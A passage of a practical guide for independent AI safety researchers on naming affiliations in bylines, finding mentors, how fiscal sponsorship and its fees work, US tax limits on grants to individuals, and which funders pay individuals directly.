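A byline should give the host's correct name without implying employment or approval. RIIS 2.0 recommends that its Fellows use "Your Name, Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0". It also accepts "Ronin Institute (RIIS 2.0)" or "RIIS 2.0" where space is short, but advises against "Ronin Institute" alone because readers could confuse it with the dissolved organization. If a journal needs an address, the city, state and zip code are enough.

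A university visitor should include their title if the format allows it, for example "Jane Smith, Visiting Researcher, Department of Philosophy, University of Exampleton". Many conference templates have room only for the institution, in which case a short note can prevent misunderstanding: "The author was an unpaid visitor at the university, which did not fund or review this work." The author should change the note if the university provided money or supervision and, if review is double-blind, leave it out until the paper is accepted.

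A researcher can sometimes keep the host's name on a paper that appears after the affiliation ends. RIIS 2.0 permits this if the author largely started and carried out the work as a member. For a new project, the author must list their current affiliation, or "Independent Researcher" if they have none. Other hosts may have different rules, so a visitor with a paper still under review should ask before leaving. Online profiles should show an end date for each past position.

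### Finding a mentor

Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research* in 2022, when he was a doctoral student who had also done independent research for about a year. He describes an apparent paradox in which existing organizations often want to hire the people who can choose a good research question, carry out the work and correct their own mistakes, while people who cannot yet do these things are unlikely to produce good research alone unless they have a mentor or exceptional talent. Doctoral programs and research teams provide people who teach these skills, but independent researchers have to find their own teachers.

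Hobbhahn still thinks independent research makes sense for someone whose agenda no organization is pursuing, such as Wentworth. It can also suit people who want part-time work, cannot get one of the few available jobs, or mainly want to learn. But he warns that a researcher without support often gets funding for a plausible proposal, meets unexpected obstacles, keeps narrowing the question, and runs out of money before finishing. A supervisor might have advised stopping or changing direction much earlier.

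A nominal affiliation would not prevent this if nobody at the host reads the drafts. Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* recommends writing a two- or three-page plan before starting, and asking a more experienced researcher whether the project is worthwhile and realistic for someone working independently. He also advises looking for collaborators, committing from the start to publish even a negative result, and applying to training programs even when admission seems unlikely.

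He argues from his own experience and many conversations, and doesn't compare mentored researchers with unmentored ones. The programs' own reports are encouraging but also lack this comparison. After its 2024 summer fellowship, which paired researchers with mentors, PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10. But the mentors were judging projects they had helped with, and the report had no comparison group of similar people working alone.

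The right program depends on whether the researcher already has an agenda. Ryan Kidd of MATS, another mentoring program, wrote in a comment on the PIBBSS funding appeal that MATS chose participants to suit its mentors' preferences rather than for their original ideas. MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, but he thought researchers who connect new theory with experiments needed more like 12 to 24 months to develop. Someone still learning how to do research may therefore gain more from joining a mentor's project, while someone with an unusual agenda needs a host willing to support it for longer.

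A university visit can provide mentorship if the faculty sponsor intends to take part. Before accepting, the researcher should ask how often they would meet, whether the sponsor would comment on drafts, and whether visitors can join the group's regular meetings. If the sponsor is only willing to sign the form, the researcher will need to find a mentor elsewhere. Even a monthly call with someone who knows the subject can help, and it requires no affiliation.

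## Fiscal sponsorship and what funders ask for

Funders usually care more about who can legally receive their money than about which institution is listed on a paper. Several AI safety funders now pay individuals directly. Others pay only organizations, so an independent researcher needs a fiscal sponsor or an employer to receive their funding. An honorary title rarely helps with either kind of funder.

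### How a sponsored grant works

A sponsored grant usually goes through six stages:

1. The researcher applies to the sponsor. Convergence Analysis asks for a short description of the program, the name of the funder and a timeline, then arranges an introductory call.
2. The two sides sign an agreement. According to the Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information*, it must confirm that the project furthers the sponsor's own charitable purposes, give the sponsor complete control over the use of the money, and set terms for ending the arrangement.
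3. The funder signs its grant agreement with the sponsor and pays the sponsor, which deducts a fee.
4. The sponsor pays the researcher and covers expenses such as travel and computing time.
5. The researcher reports on the work, and the sponsor accounts to the funder for the money.
6. When the grant runs out, the project closes. If money is left, the sponsor may agree to transfer it to another charity.

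The control clause means the sponsor has no legal duty to spend the money on the project. Without the clause, the funder would in effect be giving to a private person through a charity. A sponsor that withheld money without good reason would probably lose its other clients, but the researcher might have little legal recourse.

Comprehensive sponsorship, often called Model A, is one of the two main models sponsors use. The project legally becomes part of the sponsoring charity. Ashgro's *FAQs* describe this as its usual arrangement, with the project lead joining Ashgro as an employee. The sponsor is the employer, signs the contracts and carries the legal liability for the project. It may also own the project's equipment and intellectual property.

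Under the other model, often called Model C, the project stays legally separate and the sponsor passes the grant on to it. The researcher remains self-employed or runs a small company, and handles their own contracts and taxes. The sponsor still answers to the original funder. In one City of Portland grant program, for example, the sponsor is legally responsible for the money, the promised results and any liability related to the grant, according to the city's *Fiscal Sponsorship FAQs*. Some charities offer both models. NumFOCUS, which supports open-source scientific software, applies for grants on behalf of its sponsored projects and sometimes passes on a grant to an outside project.

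Employment is the main reason to prefer the first model. Adam Shimi, the alignment researcher in France, benefited from having an employment contract, whereas a regranting sponsor would have left him self-employed. An American sponsor may not be able to employ someone abroad, since an employer normally has to register in the country where its employee works or hire through a local company. Researchers outside the United States should ask which country's employment law would apply to the contract.

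### Choosing a sponsor

Ashgro charges 5% to 10% of a project's total revenue, depending on the project's size, complexity and number of employees. It focuses on AI safety, can work with projects in most countries, and looks for ones that are temporary or too small to run their own charity. SparkWell, a program of the non-profit Anti Entropy, has charged 7%. It takes in projects for 6 to 24 months and prepares them to become independent organizations, so it probably doesn't suit a researcher working alone on one grant.

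Convergence Analysis has sponsored a researcher's modeling project, a pandemic defense project and a partnership with a team in Oxford. According to the directory *Funding*, the AI Alignment Foundation offers independent researchers both grants and fiscal sponsorship, and was taking applications on a rolling basis in March 2026. An applicant could ask for both at once.

Another directory, *Founder Toolkit*, lists several more fiscal sponsors. Beacon sponsors researchers working on catastrophic risks. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative mainly helps university research groups. The Players Philanthropy Fund is a generalist sponsor with over 600 projects. Rethink Priorities also sponsors projects, but it designs its services for organizations that want to grow.

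A researcher may struggle to find a sponsor for a small grant, because a $15,000 grant involves much of the same paperwork as a $150,000 one. Before applying, a researcher should ask about the minimum grant size, any minimum fee, and whether the sponsor's percentage fee applies to money it did not help raise.

American charities also have to limit political work. Ashgro cannot support candidates for office and can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation, which it says would include a paper supporting a proposed AI safety bill. This matters little to someone who studies how models work internally, but a governance researcher should tell the sponsor about any planned advocacy before signing.

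Sponsors can also close. In February 2024, the Open Collective Foundation, which sponsored hundreds of American community groups, announced that it would dissolve by the end of the year. Its projects had to spend their money or transfer it elsewhere. A closure in AI safety caused less disruption. The Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund for a group of AI companies and philanthropists, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over the fund, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund announced new grantees that December. A lone researcher has no industry body to step in, so the agreement should specify how much notice the sponsor must give and where unspent money can go.

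### What happens to $100,000

The table compares different routes for a $100,000 grant to one researcher. The university rate is the 10% maximum for overhead in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*. A university might calculate this as a percentage of the whole grant or of the direct research costs, so the table shows both calculations.

| Route | Fee or overhead | Left for pay and research costs |
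|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | $0 | $100,000 |
| Sponsor charging 5% | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| Sponsor charging 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| University, 10% of the whole grant | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| University, 10% on top of direct costs | $9,091 | $90,909 |

A researcher who needs $100,000 after the fiscal sponsor takes its fee would have to request $105,263 if the fee is 5%, or $111,111 if it is 10%. Most funders expect to see the fee in the budget.

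The overhead a university charges on a grant depends on the funder's cap. Large American research universities often charge the federal government overhead of more than 50% of direct costs. At 50%, a $100,000 grant would leave $66,667 for the research. Universities also often require a member of staff to lead a grant, so an unpaid visitor may not be able to hold one through the university.

None of these figures includes the researcher's own income tax, which is due even when the salary comes from a charitable sponsor. An American employer also owes payroll taxes of 7.65% on most salaries, and a sponsor would normally take these from the project's budget. If the whole $95,000 went on employment, the salary would be about $88,250 before the employee's own taxes. A self-employed American usually pays both the employer's and the employee's share, so direct payment saves less than the table suggests.

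### Why some funders avoid paying individuals

American tax law makes it harder for a private foundation (typically funded by one donor or family) to pay an individual than for a public charity (usually funded by many sources). Under section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, a foundation can owe a 20% tax on a grant to an individual for travel, study or a similar purpose, which can include producing a report. To avoid the tax, the foundation must choose recipients on an objective and nondiscriminatory basis, using a procedure the IRS has approved in advance. A public charity doesn't need this approval, but it must be able to show that the payment served its charitable purpose.

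Donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants, are stricter still, because section 4966 of the code taxes payments from them to individuals. Ashgro says private foundations and donor-advised funds are the grantmakers that most commonly require the recipient to be a public charity. A wealthy supporter with money in a donor-advised fund may therefore be unable to use it to fund a researcher directly. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes a way around this. Donors give to Manifund, a charity that runs an online funding platform, and Manifund handles the sponsorship so that the researcher doesn't have to find a sponsor.

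Paying individuals can be difficult even for a public charity. The Long-Term Future Fund, which Wentworth recommended in 2021, closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, gave legal complexity as one of several reasons for moving on. He wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about were unusual, including some to individuals, and that they took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity that housed the fund.

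### Which funders pay individuals

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, still funds individuals. It has a full-time team and is always open to applications. It started with about $1 million, far less than the nearly $35 million its predecessor had given out since 2017. The older fund made more than 820 grants, averaging about $43,000 each, roughly a modest salary for one person. EA Funds warned that replies would be slow in the first few months, so applicants may still wait a while for a decision.

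Oliver Habryka, one of the old fund's managers, has started a larger platform called Lightcone Commons, which recruits evaluators to recommend projects to donors. Applicants do not need charitable status, since the platform pays individuals and for-profit companies as well as charities. It expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round and hoped to hold another every three months. The evaluators receive 2% of the amounts they recommend, and the platform charges 3%.

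Anyone can post a public proposal on Manifund with a minimum funding goal and a deadline. The researcher signs a grant agreement on the site and gets paid if donors offer at least the minimum by the deadline. Manifund also gives experts, called "regrantors", budgets to award, and the money can reach the researcher less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, sometimes funds individuals, but the size of its grants is an obstacle. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to people working independently, but grants typically started at $200,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving preferred that smaller projects go to other funders. Its separate call for founders has the same minimum. According to that call's *Frequently Asked Questions*, early money to develop an idea can go to an individual, but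 a larger grant to launch an organization requires a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor. Someone who wants $80,000 to work alone for a year fits neither call well. Coefficient Giving directs people who need money for independent study or a career change to a different program.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants mainly on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, has the clearest rule against paying individuals. An independent researcher must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying. A sponsor may agree to charge nothing unless the grant arrives, so this is worth asking for. The main funding round takes six to eight months. Payment to a charity then takes about 20 business days, or one to three months longer if the money comes from a donor-advised fund. SFF also makes faster "speculation grants", and most applicants for these hear back within about a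 month.

A nominal affiliation can count for little with the UK's Alignment Project, a government-led fund backed by several countries and companies. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) defines affiliation as an employment contract with the host that lasts for the whole grant. Doctoral students could not lead an application unless their university employed them, and the same rule would exclude an unpaid visiting scholar. Independent researchers could still apply. The institute said it would usually pair them with an organization to receive and manage the money, and that it had no preference for larger teams.

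The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, with an advance only in exceptional cases, so either the host or the researcher must cover the first month's costs. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for 60 awards. The Alignment Project is now closed and unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, but the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

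The AI Safety Fund is also unlikely to fund someone without an institution. On its earlier website, the fund offered grants to researchers affiliated with universities, research institutes and other organizations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the universities of Illinois and Toronto among the recipients, who were chosen from over 100 proposals. The fund is reserving its remaining money for narrowly defined projects.

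| Funder | Can it pay an individual? | Usual size of grant |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Yes | $10,000 to $150,000 |
| Lightcone Commons | Yes | Varies |
| Manifund | Yes | $5,000 to $50,000 from a regrantor |
| Coefficient Giving | In some programs | $200,000 or more in the two calls above |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Only through a fiscal sponsor | Varies |
| UK Alignment Project (closed) | Only through a host organization | £50,000 to £1 million |
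| AI Safety Fund | Probably not | Varies |

### What funders say they look for

Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, from late 2021, summarized three routes to a grant described by Habryka, then a fund manager: a clear application, a trusted reference or visible work. Wentworth added that newcomers would usually have to rely on visible work. Few people wrote a convincing application from nothing, partly because they wrote as if to an academic committee. Habryka wished they would write as if they were emailing him about their plans.

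Wentworth guessed that most people got funding if they could clearly explain which alignment problems mattered most and how they would solve them. At the time, the fund was complaining that it lacked good projects to fund. His guess may be too optimistic for a more selective funder such as the Alignment Project, which rejected more than nine in ten applicants.

More recent statements by funders mostly agree with Habryka about what matters. Manifund (2025) advises its regrantors to "fund people, not projects" and encourages them to find grants within their own networks, so a personal connection is valuable, perhaps more than Habryka's list suggests. Manifund also thinks public endorsements from two regrantors probably helped Timaeus, an AI safety research group, raise more money from SFF. The Transformative AI Fund wants to reach people without such connections and takes applications from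 anyone. But it believes the field is more short of organizations than of researchers, so it may prefer a proposal that could grow into a team over another year of solo work.

Coefficient Giving comes closest to contradicting Habryka. In its governance call, it said it would generally prefer applicants working with institutions such as think tanks or academic labs, because these can help plan, carry out and publicize a project. A nominal affiliation would provide little of that help. A researcher applying to a similar call would do better to name a collaborator at an institution and explain what that person will do. Coefficient Giving also suggested that applicants without a track record name advisers with relevant expertise.

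Steven Byrnes got his first grant through his blogging, after a rejection. He took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019 while working in industry, at first hoping only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad, by his own account, but he blogged about better ones for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund turned him down and told him what was missing. He found the advice hard to follow with a full-time job, but his application had been forwarded to other funders, and a few months later one of them offered him a grant. He kept his job until he had the new income.

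Applicants who let a funder share their application have a better chance of being considered by another funder. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it passed applications on to Lightcone Commons only if the applicants had given permission.
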